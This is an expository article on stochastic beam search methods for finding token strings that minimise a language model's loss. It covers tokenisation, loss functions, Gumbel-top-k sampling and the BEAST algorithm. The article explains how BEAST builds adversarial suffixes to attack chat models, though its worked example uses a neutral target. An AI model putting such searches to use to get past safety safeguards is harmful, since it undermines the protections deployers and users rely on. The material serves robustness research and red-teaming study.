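# Stochastic beam search for token strings that minimise a language model's loss

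## The problem of finding a token string with low loss

A language model is a program that reads a piece of text and computes how probable each possible next piece is. Researchers often want to find an input that produces a particular behaviour, such as the model outputting a given sentence or a given internal unit becoming active. So that a computer can search for this input, they express the behaviour as a number, the loss, which is small when the model behaves as specified. Stochastic beam search is a family of search algorithms that build the input piece by piece, keep a small set of promising partial inputs at each step, and use random draws to propose, score or select them.

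Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) present *TROPT*, a software library that gathers behind one interface many algorithms for finding low-loss token strings. They list a wide range of uses, including testing models against adversarial inputs, auditing what models have memorised, probing their internals, and recovering the prompt behind a generated image. They argue that these are all the same algorithmic problem. The problem itself is deterministic, and randomness comes from the methods used to solve it.

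### Tokens, probabilities and perplexity

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary, usually words or parts of words. Using single characters instead would make the input several times longer, since the average English word has about five characters according to a lecture from the University of Washington. A vocabulary of whole words would still lack some words that appear in text, even if it were as large as a dictionary (about 170,000 words). The usual compromise is byte-pair encoding. As the University of Washington's *Tokenization* slides describe it, the procedure starts with single characters, finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring units in a large collection of text, makes that pair a new unit, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the desired size. Common words end up as one token and rare ones as several.

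Given some text, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities add up to 1. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully ...", most readers would expect "blue" or "clear" next, and hardly anyone would expect "refrigerator". The notation p(y | x) means the probability of token y after the text x.

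The probability of an output longer than one token is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given the earlier tokens. If "The lake is calm" has four tokens, to which the model assigns probabilities 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4, the sentence has probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.004. Such products soon become too small to handle comfortably, so people usually add logarithms instead. The natural logarithms here are −0.69, −1.61, −2.30 and −0.92, which sum to −5.52. Flipping the sign gives a negative log-probability of 5.52. The negative log-probability is zero for a certain output and grows as the output becomes less probable.

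The literature often uses two related quantities, cross-entropy and perplexity. Cross-entropy compares a reference distribution q with the model's distribution p by the formula −Σ q(v) log p(v), summed over all tokens v. When the reference is the token that actually occurs, q is 1 for that token and 0 elsewhere, so the cross-entropy is the token's negative log-probability. The average over the example's four tokens is 5.52 / 4 = 1.38. Perplexity is the exponential of that average, here about 4, which means the model's uncertainty is on average that of a choice among four equally probable tokens. A model that assigned equal probability to each of 32,000 tokens would have a cross-entropy of 10.4 and a perplexity of 32,000.

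### How many strings there are

The search problem in its plainest form is to find, among all strings x of n tokens, the one with the smallest loss L(x). Ben-Tov and Sharif state it a little more generally. The string sits at a marked place between some fixed text before it and some fixed text after it, either of which may be empty, and there may be several such settings at once:

minimise over x: L(x) = Σᵢ ℓ(model(beforeᵢ + x + afterᵢ), targetᵢ)

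Here ℓ is the loss in a single setting, and the plus signs inside the bracket join pieces of text. An evaluation is one forward pass of the model that scores one candidate string on one input, so a string that has to work in ten settings needs ten evaluations.

A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, strings of 20 tokens. Scoring them all at a million per second would take about 10⁷⁶ years. Twenty is a normal length, and Ben-Tov and Sharif use it to compare fourteen search methods on language models. They also forbid special tokens and tokens with characters outside the basic Latin set, as is common in other studies, but such restrictions barely help because removing half the vocabulary would still leave 10⁸⁴ strings.

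Nobody can check every string or, in general, prove that the best one found has the lowest possible loss. But a search can evaluate a few thousand or a few million strings that seem likely to have low loss.

### Three losses

The most common loss asks for a chosen output. *Claudini* (2026), a study in which AI agents write and improve search algorithms of this kind, calls it the token-forcing loss; the name used here is target-forcing loss. For a target of m tokens t₁, …, tₘ it is

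L(x) = −Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

where x stands for the string together with whatever fixed text surrounds it. This is the negative log-probability from the lake example: a string after which the model gave the four tokens those four probabilities would have a loss of 5.52. The model does not have to generate anything. Since the target is known beforehand, the program can append it to the input and read off all m probabilities from one forward pass.

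Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues (2024) write the same loss as a perplexity, exp(L(x) / m), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute*, the paper that introduced the beam search method BEAST. For a fixed target, both versions rank all strings in the same order, so a rule that only ranks candidates keeps the same ones under either. The gaps between values differ, so a rule that turns losses into selection probabilities can behave differently.

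The target does not have to be meaningful text. *Claudini* includes a test in which the target is ten tokens drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary and the only input is a string of 15 tokens. A random target offers no semantic shortcut, so a low loss reflects the quality of the search. A good string should exist, because the input is longer than the target and could in principle contain the target and an instruction to repeat it.

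Strings that minimise the target-forcing loss alone are often gibberish. A fluency penalty counteracts this by adding the average negative log-probability of the string's own tokens:

L_λ(x) = L(x) + λ · (1/n) Σⱼ −log p(xⱼ | x₁, …, xⱼ₋₁)

The weight λ sets how much fluency counts relative to forcing the target. Suppose a gibberish string has a target-forcing loss of 2.0 and an average fluency loss of 9.0 per token, while a more natural string has 3.5 and 4.0. With λ = 0.1 the totals are 2.9 and 3.9, so the search prefers the gibberish. With λ = 0.5 they are 6.5 and 5.5, so it prefers the natural string. The two tie at λ = 0.3. There is no correct value, and methods set it differently. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025), in *ADAPT*, describe an earlier method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization, that keeps a population of strings and gives each its own λ. Their own method raises the weight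 gradually during the search and penalises only strings less fluent than a threshold the user can set.

Cardoso and colleagues work with a different kind of goal. While a model processes text it computes long lists of numbers, its activations, and researchers try to find directions among them that correspond to recognisable features of the input. One tool for this is a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network trained to reconstruct an activation vector by way of a much wider layer in which most entries are zero. Each entry of the wide layer is a candidate feature. To find out what entry i responds to, one can search for a string that makes it as large as possible, which amounts to minimising

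L(x) = −fᵢ(h(x))

where h(x) is the model's activation vector at a chosen place in the string and fᵢ is the value of entry i. The alternative is to run the model over a large body of text and collect the passages with the highest values. That works well when thousands of features share the cost of a single pass over the text, and badly when someone has one unusual direction to examine. A fluency penalty can go on top of this loss just as well.

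### Why gradient descent does not apply directly

Gradient descent trains a neural network by computing how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each parameter, then adjusting every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The same method works on images because a pixel's brightness can change slightly, but it cannot be applied directly to tokens, which are discrete. The model receives each token as an index, such as 4,127, which selects one row of a table of vectors called embeddings. There is no token 4,127.01, and token 4,128 may be unrelated to token 4,127.

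Cardoso and colleagues explain the usual way around this. Looking up row i of the table gives the same result as multiplying the table by a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else. The multiplication has a derivative, so one backward pass through the model estimates, for every position in the string and every token in the vocabulary, how the loss would change if that token stood there.

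This estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly, but replacing a token can change its embedding by a large amount. Suppose for illustration that embeddings were single numbers, that three tokens sat at 0, 1 and 4, and that the loss at a point e were (e − 1.5)². The current token, at 0, has a loss of 2.25 and a slope of −3. The linear estimate is therefore −0.75 for the token at 1 and −9.75 for the token at 4. Their true losses are 0.25 and 6.25, so the token with the lowest estimated loss has the highest true loss of the three. Gradients are still useful for drawing up a shortlist. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), the standard method for replacing tokens in a complete string, uses them this way and then runs the model on the shortlisted candidates to compute their true losses. Other methods let the embeddings move freely and convert them back to real tokens during or after the search,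 but the loss may jump when they do.

Whether gradients are available at all depends on how much of the model the searcher can reach.

| Access | What the searcher obtains | Losses within reach |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Activations, probabilities and gradients | All three |
| Output probabilities | The probability of each next token, for any input | Target-forcing loss, with or without a fluency penalty |
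| Text only | The model's written reply | None of the three directly; only scores computed from the reply |

Ben-Tov and Sharif point out that a method needs both the model access its search requires and the access its loss requires. A beam search never computes a gradient, but it needs the probabilities of the target's tokens to minimise a target-forcing loss, and the model's weights to minimise an activation loss. The original BEAST also uses the model's probabilities to suggest new tokens. A variant that takes suggestions from a second model can run against a model that returns only text, if the loss depends only on the reply. A gradient-free method is therefore not necessarily black-box, although Ben-Tov and Sharif, like much of the field, call BEAST black-box.

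### Greedy search and beam search

Without gradients, the natural approach is to build the string from left to right. Greedy search scores candidates for the first token and keeps the one with the lowest loss. It then repeats this for each following token until the string has length n, without revising earlier choices.

Beam search hedges. It has two settings, the beam width b, which is the number of strings it keeps, and the expansion factor k, the number of next tokens it tries for each. In the deterministic version:

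1. Score the possible first tokens and keep the b with the lowest loss. These form the beam.
2. Append k different tokens to each string in the beam, which gives b × k candidates.
3. Evaluate all the candidates, keep the b with the lowest loss and discard the rest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the strings have n tokens, then return the best one.

Greedy search is the case b = 1.

A small tree shows the difference. The vocabulary has three tokens, `a`, `b` and `c`, the strings have length two, and k is 3, so that the search tries every continuation of whatever it keeps. (Letters in this typeface are tokens, and have nothing to do with the width b.)

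| First token | Its loss alone | followed by `a` | followed by `b` | followed by `c` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `a` | 3.0 | 2.8 | **2.6** | 3.5 |
| `b` | 3.2 | 3.3 | 2.5 | **1.9** |
| `c` | 4.0 | **0.4** | 4.1 | 3.9 |

With width 1, the search keeps `a`, because 3.0 is the lowest loss in the first column, and ends at `ab` with a loss of 2.6. With width 2, it keeps `a` and `b` and ends at `bc` with a loss of 1.9. It needs width 3 to keep `c` after the first step and find `ca`, whose loss of 0.4 is far below every other loss in the table.

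On this small tree, the width-3 search makes 3 + 9 = 12 evaluations, more than the nine needed to score every two-token string directly. The search saves evaluations when strings are longer. Ben-Tov and Sharif run BEAST with b = 15 and k = 15 on strings of 20 tokens. The method draws its first 15 tokens without scoring them, then scores 225 candidates in each of 19 rounds, for a total of 4,275 evaluations, whereas there are 10⁹⁰ possible strings. Trying the entire vocabulary after each of the 15 strings would take 480,000 evaluations per round, so k has to be small, and the choice of which k tokens to try matters a great deal.

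### The loss of an unfinished string

`c` looked so bad because the first step of the search compared the losses of one-token strings, which were 3.0, 3.2 and 4.0. The relevant losses were those of their best completions, 2.6, 1.9 and 0.4, which in this tree rank the three strings in the opposite order.

The problem is easier in older uses of beam search. A translation program typically looks for the most probable output sentence, and the loss of a sentence is the sum of the negative log-probabilities of its own tokens. Each new token adds zero or more to that sum, so the partial loss is a lower bound on the final loss. Once the program has a complete sentence with a loss of 4, it can safely discard a half-finished one with a loss of 5.

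The target-forcing loss has no such property. It is summed over the tokens of the target, and every token appended to the string changes the context in which the model predicts all of them. For example, a search with the target "The lake is calm" might be building an instruction to repeat that sentence. Until the sentence begins to appear in the string, the model has nothing to repeat, and the loss may be no better than that of random words. BEAST scores each candidate with the closing part of the chat format already attached, so an unfinished string is scored as if it were finished. The next token can make the loss fall steeply, as from `c` to `ca`, or rise, as from `c` to `cb`. A prefix's loss doesn't equal the loss of its best completion, and it is not an upper or lower bound on that loss.

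Discarding strings based on that number is therefore a heuristic. It works to the extent that good prefixes tend to have good completions, which may hold for one model and loss but not for another. A wider beam lowers the risk of discarding the right prefix, but it can still end with a higher loss than a narrower one. Add a third token to the tree above, and suppose that `ab` has a continuation with a loss of 0.2, while no string that begins with `bc` or `bb` has a loss below 1.0. The width-1 search keeps `ab` after two steps and finds the continuation with a loss of 0.2. The width-2 search drops `ab`, which has a loss of 2.6, because `bc` (1.9) and `bb` (2.5) both have lower losses, so it ends no lower than 1.0.

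The loss can rise as a string grows, so BEAST records the best string it has scored at any length from two tokens up and returns it at the end. *Claudini*, which compares methods at a fixed length, changed BEAST to return only the best full-length string.

For activation losses, Cardoso and colleagues read the feature at the last position of the string, and appending a token moves that position. If the feature responds to a single word, the search may append that word over and over, when a better string might keep the word at the end and improve what comes before it. Their beam search therefore also inserts tokens in the middle of the string, which a purely left-to-right search cannot do.

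### Strings that change when they become text

A search over tokens can also return a token string that no one can produce by typing. Several token strings can correspond to the same text, but the tokeniser always turns that text into the same one. Suppose the search finds that `cal` followed by `m` has a very low loss. Joined together, these tokens spell "calm", and if the vocabulary has a token for the whole word, the tokeniser will produce that one token instead. The model then receives a different input, and the loss that the search measured no longer applies.

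The standard precaution is to convert each candidate to text, tokenise the text again, and reject the candidate if the tokens differ. Ben-Tov and Sharif apply such a filter in most of their token-replacing methods. One method in their comparison instead retokenises each candidate and scores the resulting tokens, so the loss it records is for a token string that the tokeniser produces from text.

According to *AdversariaLLM* (2025), another software library for robustness research, a round trip on the candidate alone is not enough, because tokens can also merge where the candidate meets the surrounding text. If the fixed text ends in "the lake is" and the candidate begins with `land`, the joined text reads "the lake island", and the tokeniser may well produce one token for "island". The candidate would then fail the check in context even if it passed alone. The library therefore tokenises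 the whole conversation at once, including the fixed markers of the chat format, and compares the full sequence.

In 3,000 runs of GCG with 750,000 candidates in total, this stricter filter caught 2% more unreachable strings than existing implementations did, or about five per run. These strings appeared in 94% of the runs, and in some cases as many as 15% of the candidates that had passed the older filters were unreachable. *AdversariaLLM* also reports up to 28% higher success rates on some models after its corrections, with the same weights, data and algorithm. That figure covers several corrections, including fixes for misplaced spaces and wrong end-of-turn markers, so it does not isolate the filter's effect.

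How much this matters depends on the purpose. Hosted models accept only text, so an unreachable string is useless for them. Someone who has the weights can feed in tokens directly, and an unreachable string may still be informative for studying an internal feature, though it would never occur as an input in ordinary use. Targets need the same care, and *Claudini* leaves out random targets that do not survive the round trip. In a beam search, each appended token creates new joins with the token before it and the fixed text after it, so the string has to pass the check again at every step.

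## Random sampling inside a beam search

Each step of a beam search appends new tokens, scores the resulting candidates and keeps some of them. Any of these operations can be random. The search can sample the k tokens that it tries after each string, so the continuations it considers depend on the proposal distribution. It can also use random scores, either by estimating the loss from a few sampled inputs or by adding noise on purpose, so a candidate's score varies between runs. Finally, it can choose at random which candidates to keep, so one with a high loss can stay while one with a low loss drops out.

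A beam search can use randomness when it proposes candidates, scores them or chooses which to keep. In the three-token tree of the previous section, a narrow beam missed the best string, `ca`, because `c` alone had a loss of 4.0. Suppose the width-3 search still scored all three first tokens, but then drew only two of the three possible second tokens for each, with every pair equally likely. It would evaluate `ca` in two runs out of three on average. A width-1 search with exact scores always keeps `a`, whose loss is 3.0. Adding noise of up to one unit either way to each score would sometimes put `c` ahead, and choosing the token to keep at random could give `c` a one-in-five chance. Only the proposals are random in BEAST, which keeps the b candidates with the lowest loss.

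### One name for different algorithms

The term "stochastic beam search" does not specify which of these a method does. In the textbook section *Population-Based Methods*, it is a local search that keeps a fixed number of complete solutions and repeatedly generates small variations on each. An ordinary beam search would keep the best variations, which often cluster around one mediocre solution. The stochastic version chooses which variations to keep at random, with a bias towards good ones. A standard rule, written here for a loss, gives a solution with loss L a probability proportional to exp(−L/T). Lowering the temperature T strengthens the bias, from an almost uniform draw at high T to one that nearly always picks the best solutions at low T. The same solution can be picked for several places in the beam.

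*Stochastic Beams and Where to Find Them* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2019) gives the same name to an algorithm with a different purpose. This algorithm builds strings from left to right to draw b different strings from a language model's own distribution, for example b different translations of a sentence. It uses no external loss. Unlike the textbook method, it has a theorem describing which sets of strings it returns and how often.

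### Drawing strings without replacement

Suppose a model can output only four strings: "still water" with probability 0.5, "calm water" with 0.3, "clear water" with 0.15 and "still air" with 0.05. Someone who wants two different strings could sample twice, but the two draws would be the same with probability 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.15² + 0.05² = 0.365. Sampling without replacement avoids this by removing the first string drawn and rescaling the remaining probabilities to add up to 1 before the second draw.

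The chance of drawing "still water" and then "calm water" is 0.5 × 0.3/0.5 = 0.3. The reverse order has a chance of 0.3 × 0.5/0.7 = 0.214. A beam has no use for the order, and *Estimating Gradients for Discrete Random Variables by Sampling without Replacement* (2020) defines an unordered sample as an ordered one with the order thrown away. Adding the two cases gives about 0.51 for the pair. In general, the probability of drawing the strings y₁, …, y_b in that order is

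p(y₁) × p(y₂) / (1 − p(y₁)) × … × p(y_b) / (1 − p(y₁) − … − p(y_{b−1}))

Summing over all pairs, we find that a sample of two includes "still water" with probability 0.83, "calm water" with 0.67, "clear water" with 0.37 and "still air" with 0.13. These probabilities are not proportional to the original ones. "Still water" is ten times as probable as "still air", but only about six times as likely to be sampled.

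The Gumbel-top-k trick draws the whole sample at once. It adds G = −log(−log U) to each string's log-probability, with a separate U drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 for each string. G follows a Gumbel distribution, and the sum is the string's perturbed log-probability. The string with the highest sum is a sample from the original distribution, a result known as the Gumbel-Max trick. Taking the k highest gives a sample of size k without replacement. Here k is the beam width b, not the expansion factor. Kool and colleagues credit the observation to a 2014 blog post by Tim Vieira and include a proof.

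Here is one draw for the four strings:

| String | Probability | U | Perturbed log-probability | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| still water | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.61 | 1.83 |
| calm water | 0.30 | 0.20 | −1.68 | 5.36 |
| clear water | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| still air | 0.05 | 0.60 | −2.32 | 10.22 |

The two highest values belong to "clear water" and "still water", so these form the sample.

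The last column helps explain why the trick works. It is e raised to minus the perturbed log-probability, which simplifies to −log(U)/p. This number behaves like the waiting time for a random event with an average rate of p, and the highest perturbed log-probability corresponds to the shortest wait. When several such events are independent, each comes first with a probability proportional to its rate, so "still water" comes first half the time. Once one event has happened, the others are no closer to happening than they were at the start, and their rates are unchanged. Each remaining string therefore comes second with exactly its rescaled probability, as in sampling without replacement.

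*A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions for Discrete Stochasticity* (2021) points out that this is analogous to weighted reservoir sampling, a method for drawing from a stream of items. A program can keep the highest perturbed values in a queue as items arrive, without storing the full list. But it still has to process every item once, which is impossible for 10⁹⁰ strings.

### Scores for unfinished strings

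The 2019 algorithm gets around this by giving perturbed scores to unfinished strings as well. A prefix's score is the highest perturbed log-probability among all its completions, which corresponds to the waiting time until the first of them arrives. The completions of `still` arrive independently at rates 0.5 and 0.05, so the first arrives at rate 0.55, which is also the probability that the model assigns to `still` as the first token. The program can therefore draw the score of `still` from that probability without listing any completions, and it computes scores further down the tree only if it needs them.

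The full procedure is:

1. Start with the empty string, which has log-probability 0, and give it a score of 0.
2. Run the model once on each string in the beam to get the probability of every possible next token, and compute the log-probability of each extended string.
3. For each extended string, draw a raw score g by adding fresh Gumbel noise to its log-probability. Let Z be the highest raw score among the extensions of the same parent and S the parent's own score. Replace each g by −log(e^(−S) − e^(−Z) + e^(−g)).
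4. Keep the b extended strings with the highest adjusted scores, whichever parents they come from.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the strings are complete.

A parent's score is by definition the highest among its descendants, so step 3 adjusts the scores of its extensions to make the best one equal the parent's score and keep the others below it. In terms of waiting times, the formula shifts all the siblings by the same amount so that the earliest arrives when the parent does. The starting score can be fixed at 0 because, in the Gumbel-Max trick, the highest score is independent of which string has it.

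With b = 2 and the four strings from before, the empty string has a waiting time of e⁰ = 1. Suppose the raw waiting times are 1.8 for `still`, 5.4 for `calm` and 0.7 for `clear`. The earliest must equal 1.0, so all three increase by 0.3, to 2.1, 5.7 and 1.0. The beam keeps `clear` and `still`. Suppose the two continuations of `still` have raw times of 0.8 for `water` and 4.5 for `air`. The earlier must equal 2.1, so they become 2.1 and 5.8. `clear` has only one continuation, which also has a waiting time of 1.0. The sample is "clear water" and "still water", and the program never ran the model on `calm`. An ordinary beam search of width 2 returns "still water" and "calm water" every time.

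Discarding `calm` lost nothing, because none of its completions could arrive earlier than 5.7. Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2020) prove in *Ancestral Gumbel-Top-k Sampling for Sampling Without Replacement* that this holds in general. Each of the b prefixes in the beam has at least one completion with the same score as the prefix, and these b completions are all different because no two prefixes share a completion. A discarded prefix has a lower score than all b prefixes, and none of its completions can exceed that score. At least b complete strings therefore score higher than every completion of the discarded prefix, so none of those completions belongs in the final sample. This argument does not apply to the target-forcing loss, because the loss of an unfinished string does not bound the losses of its completions.

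The algorithm needs at most b × n model evaluations for strings of n tokens, the same number as drawing b strings with replacement. It runs the model on the whole beam at once, which is fast on parallel hardware but can do slightly more work than necessary. The 2020 version also allows a search that returns the same kind of sample but extends only the highest-scoring unfinished string at each step. In an example with three binary choices and a sample of three, this search needs five evaluations in five rounds, while running the whole beam at once needs six in three rounds.

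### What the guarantee requires

The argument requires the probability of a prefix to equal the sum of the probabilities of its completions. In the example, `still` has 0.55, which is 0.5 + 0.05. A language model satisfies this automatically, because its next-token probabilities after any prefix add up to 1. Changing the temperature at every token preserves the property, since the adjusted probabilities still add up to 1, and the search then samples from the adjusted distribution. Common adjustments to beam search can break the property, and Kool and colleagues switched off two of them in their experiments: length normalisation (rescaling scores so that long strings are not at a disadvantage) and early stopping. Scores taken from an external loss need not satisfy the property.

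Carrying the noise over from a prefix to its extensions also matters. A simpler design would run an ordinary beam search and draw the survivors afresh at each step, without replacement, according to the probabilities of the unfinished strings. An improbable string would then have to survive a new draw after every token. In the four-string example, drawing independently at both steps lowers the chance of getting "clear water" from 0.37 to 0.33. The effect grows with length, so a prefix with an even chance in each of ten independent draws survives all of them only about once in a thousand runs. Forcing each chosen prefix to produce exactly one completion would avoid the repeated draws, but then the sample could never contain two strings with the same beginning. Kool and colleagues describe their method as a soft commitment. A prefix with a lucky score keeps it and leaves the beam only when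 other strings score higher.

Meister, Amini and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional Poisson Stochastic Beam Search*, draw a new random sample at every step, and argue that this is the more natural way to make a beam search random. Their method can be pictured as tossing a biased coin for every candidate and starting over unless exactly b coins come up heads. The probability of choosing a set of candidates is then proportional to the product of its members' weights, and they give a candidate of probability p the weight p/(1 − p). A dynamic programme computes these probabilities efficiently, without repeated tossing. If the method chose two of the four complete strings in one step, it would pick "still water" and "calm water" with probability 0.56, compared with 0.51 for sampling without replacement. Raising the weights to the power 1/τ and letting τ shrink to zero turns the method into ordinary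 beam search. The method has to estimate how likely a given string is to be in the final beam, because an exact calculation would mean summing over every possible sequence of beams.

### Tests on translation

Kool and colleagues tested their algorithm on machine translation, where several good but different outputs are useful. They used an existing English–French model to produce 5, 10 or 20 translations of each of the 3,003 sentences in a standard test set. They measured quality with BLEU, which scores how much a translation's wording overlaps with a reference translation. They measured diversity as the fraction of word sequences that were unique across a sentence's translations, averaged over sequence lengths of one to four words.

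The comparison included ordinary sampling, ordinary beam search and diverse beam search, a deterministic method that Vijayakumar and colleagues published in 2018. Diverse beam search divides the beam into groups and extends them one after another. At each step, it subtracts a penalty, called the diversity strength, from the score of any token that earlier groups chose at that step. Suppose the first group begins with `still`, which has a log-probability of −0.60. A strength of 0.8 lowers the score of `still` to −1.40 for the second group, which then prefers `calm` at −1.20. With a strength of 0.5, the score is −1.10 and the second group also begins with `still`. Kool and colleagues set the number of groups equal to the number of translations, which Vijayakumar and colleagues had found to work best, and varied the strength from 0.1 to 0.8. For the other methods, they varied the temperature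 over the same range.

At equal diversity, stochastic beam search had higher average and best BLEU scores. At equal BLEU, its translations were significantly more diverse than those from diverse beam search. At temperatures below 0.5, the best translation in its sample was about as good as the best from ordinary beam search, despite the greater variety. The best translations from ordinary sampling and from diverse beam search were worse. Ordinary sampling had a higher average score but less diversity. Kool and colleagues suggest this may be because it drew the same good translations repeatedly.

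These results come from one model and one pair of languages, but Meister and colleagues repeated the comparison on the same sentences with a different model. Although they were proposing a competing method, they recommend the 2019 algorithm for producing diverse sets because it offered a better range of trade-offs between diversity and BLEU. Temperature had almost no effect on the diversity of their own method's output, and they found no theoretical explanation for this.

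A sample without replacement can also be used to estimate averages over everything the model might output, such as its expected BLEU score. A plain average of the b strings would give improbable ones too much influence, so each string gets the weight p/q. Here q = 1 − exp(−p·t) is the probability that the string's waiting time is shorter than t, the waiting time of the first string to miss the sample. Kool and colleagues repeated such estimates 100 times for each of three sentences, with samples of up to 250 translations. With the weights rescaled to add up to 1, the estimates varied significantly less than those from ordinary sampling at temperatures below 0.5, and about as much at 0.5. This is expected, because a low temperature concentrates the probability on few strings and ordinary sampling then keeps returning duplicates. In the experiments of Meister and colleagues, estimates from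 their own method varied even less.

### From probable strings to good ones

In these methods, the model's probability determines what the search returns, and BLEU only measures the outcome afterwards. A search for low loss has a different aim. Suppose an external loss is lowest for "still air", which has probability 0.05. A width-2 beam search on probability would never return it. A sample of two without replacement contains it with probability 0.13, compared with just under 0.10 for two ordinary draws. A sample of four without replacement is certain to contain it, while four ordinary draws include it less than a fifth of the time. Avoiding duplicates helps, but the order in which the search visits strings still doesn't depend on the loss. Lowering the temperature to 0.5, which improves translations, would cut the probability of "still air" to 0.007.

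People have joined the two aims in combinatorial problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities. A neural network can build a route city by city, much as a language model builds a sentence, and a program can compute the exact length of any finished route. Pirnay and Grimm (2024), in *Self-Improvement for Neural Combinatorial Optimization*, train such a network on its own best solutions. In each training round, they use stochastic beam search to draw 128 solutions to each of 1,000 random problems, and the network learns to imitate the best solution to each problem. Duplicates are a serious problem with ordinary sampling. They cite an earlier experiment in which about 88% of 1,280 ordinary samples were duplicates on routes through 50 cities, and about 17% on routes through 100.

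The program draws the 128 solutions in four batches of 32. After each batch, it subtracts each drawn solution's probability from all the prefixes that lead to it, so later batches cannot repeat it. In the four-string example, drawing "clear water" and "still water" would leave `still` with 0.05 and `calm` with 0.3, which rescale to 0.14 and 0.86.

The program also uses the external objective at this step. It estimates the average quality of the network's solutions, using weights of the p/q kind. For each solution drawn, it multiplies the remaining probability of the choices that led there by exp(σ × advantage), where the advantage is the solution's quality minus that average and σ is a step size. If "still water" had an advantage of 1, "clear water" had average quality and σ were 0.3, the remaining weight of `still` would rise from 0.05 to 0.067, and the chance that the next draw is "still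 air" would rise from 0.14 to 0.18.

The table shows how much longer the trained networks' routes were than those of a strong conventional solver, both for the shortest-route problem and for a harder one in which vehicles with limited capacity make deliveries. The networks built each route greedily, and all were trained on problems with 100 stops.

| Source of the training examples | Shortest route, 100 stops | Shortest route, 1,000 stops | Deliveries, 100 stops | Deliveries, 1,000 stops |
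|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional solver | 0.40% | 1.72% | 3.03% | 5.30% |
| Sampling without replacement | 0.44% | 2.34% | 3.93% | 8.47% |
| The same, with reweighting | 0.41% | 2.11% | 3.26% | 8.33% |

Sampling without replacement alone came close to expert examples on the easier problem, and reweighting brought the network closer in every column. Once training was well under way, the reweighted version also excluded the least probable choices from the early batches, so reweighting may not account for all of the gain.

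Pirnay and Grimm score only finished solutions, so they avoid judging prefixes by an unreliable partial loss. Their network also learns, over successive training rounds, to give good solutions a high probability. A language model has not been trained this way for an arbitrary loss, and the strings that minimise a target-forcing loss are often gibberish, to which the model assigns a very low probability. Sampling from the model will rarely produce them unless the search also uses the loss to choose which strings to keep.

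## Proposing new tokens by sampling from a language model

In BEAST, a language model proposes the next tokens, and the search keeps the strings with the lowest loss. Sadasivan and colleagues designed BEAST to attack chat models within a minute on a single GPU, but it works with any loss that a program can compute for a string.

In their setting, the string comes at the end of a user's message, after some fixed text and before the markers that close the message. The search has these steps:

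1. Run the model on the fixed text and draw b different first tokens from its next-token probabilities. These form the beam, and the search does not score them.
2. Run the model on the fixed text followed by each string in the beam, and draw k different next tokens for each.
3. Attach the closing markers to each of the b × k candidates and compute its loss.
4. Keep the b candidates with the lowest loss.
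5. If the best of them has a lower loss than every earlier string, record it.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the strings have n tokens, then return the recorded string.

Only steps 1 and 2 are random. Sampling without replacement is much simpler here than in the algorithm of Kool and colleagues, because it applies separately to the next tokens of each string and not to whole strings. It still rules out duplicates, because the beam starts with b different tokens, strings with different beginnings stay different, and no string receives the same continuation twice in one round.

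### Two rounds with a neutral target

Suppose the fixed text is "Describe the view.", the target is "The lake is calm", and b and k are both 2. The search draws `In` and `Mention` as first tokens. The table shows the next two rounds, with invented numbers.

| Round | String in the beam | Token drawn | Its probability | Loss of the new string | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `In` | `one` | 0.20 | 5.1 | no |
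| 1 | `In` | `a` | 0.15 | 5.4 | no |
| 1 | `Mention` | `the` | 0.45 | 4.2 | yes |
| 1 | `Mention` | `any` | 0.10 | 4.9 | yes |
| 2 | `Mention the` | `weather` | 0.06 | 4.4 | no |
| 2 | `Mention the` | `lake` | 0.02 | 2.6 | yes |
| 2 | `Mention any` | `water` | 0.03 | 3.7 | yes |
| 2 | `Mention any` | `animals` | 0.08 | 5.3 | no |

After the first round, both strings in the beam begin with `Mention`, and the search cannot return to `In`. After the second round, the best string has a loss of 2.6, so the model gives the target a probability of about 0.07, compared with 0.015 one round earlier. If the lowest loss in a third round were 2.9, the search would still continue from the longer strings, but it would return `Mention the lake` if no later string had a loss below 2.6.

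The search samples candidate tokens using the probabilities in the fourth column, then uses the losses to choose which to keep. Drawing `lake` was lucky, because a token with a probability of 0.02 appears in two draws only about 4% of the time, however much it would lower the loss.

### Which strings the search can reach

Sampling from the model needs no gradients, and it narrows tens of thousands of possible tokens to a few that plausibly continue the text. Because each token is a fairly probable continuation, the string tends to have low perplexity without a fluency penalty in the loss. The model was also trained on text split in the tokeniser's usual way, so it rarely proposes unusual splits such as `cal` followed by `m`.

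A disadvantage of sampling is that the search rarely tries strings to which the model assigns a low probability. A token with probability p appears at least once in k independent draws with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is about 1.5% for p = 0.001 and k = 15. If the token had probability 0.001 after each of 15 strings, it would appear among the 225 candidates in about one round in five. But if a particular string needed three such tokens in a row, the chance of drawing all three would be about three in a million, even if the search kept the string after each step.

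For BEAST, 1.5% is a minimum, because drawing one token without replacement raises the probabilities of those that remain. The actual figure is much higher when the model is confident. Suppose that after `New` the model gives `York` a probability of 0.9 and a hundred other tokens 0.001 each. `York` is almost always one of the 15 tokens drawn. The other 14 are drawn from the hundred equally likely tokens, so each of those appears about 14% of the time.

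The expansion factor k controls how far the search departs from ordinary text. With k = 1, the search would have b candidates for b places, so it would sample b strings and return the best one it had seen. If k were the size of the vocabulary, the search would try every token and the model's probabilities would not matter. Sadasivan and colleagues set b equal to k throughout, and report that increasing both makes the search more successful but slower, and its strings less readable.

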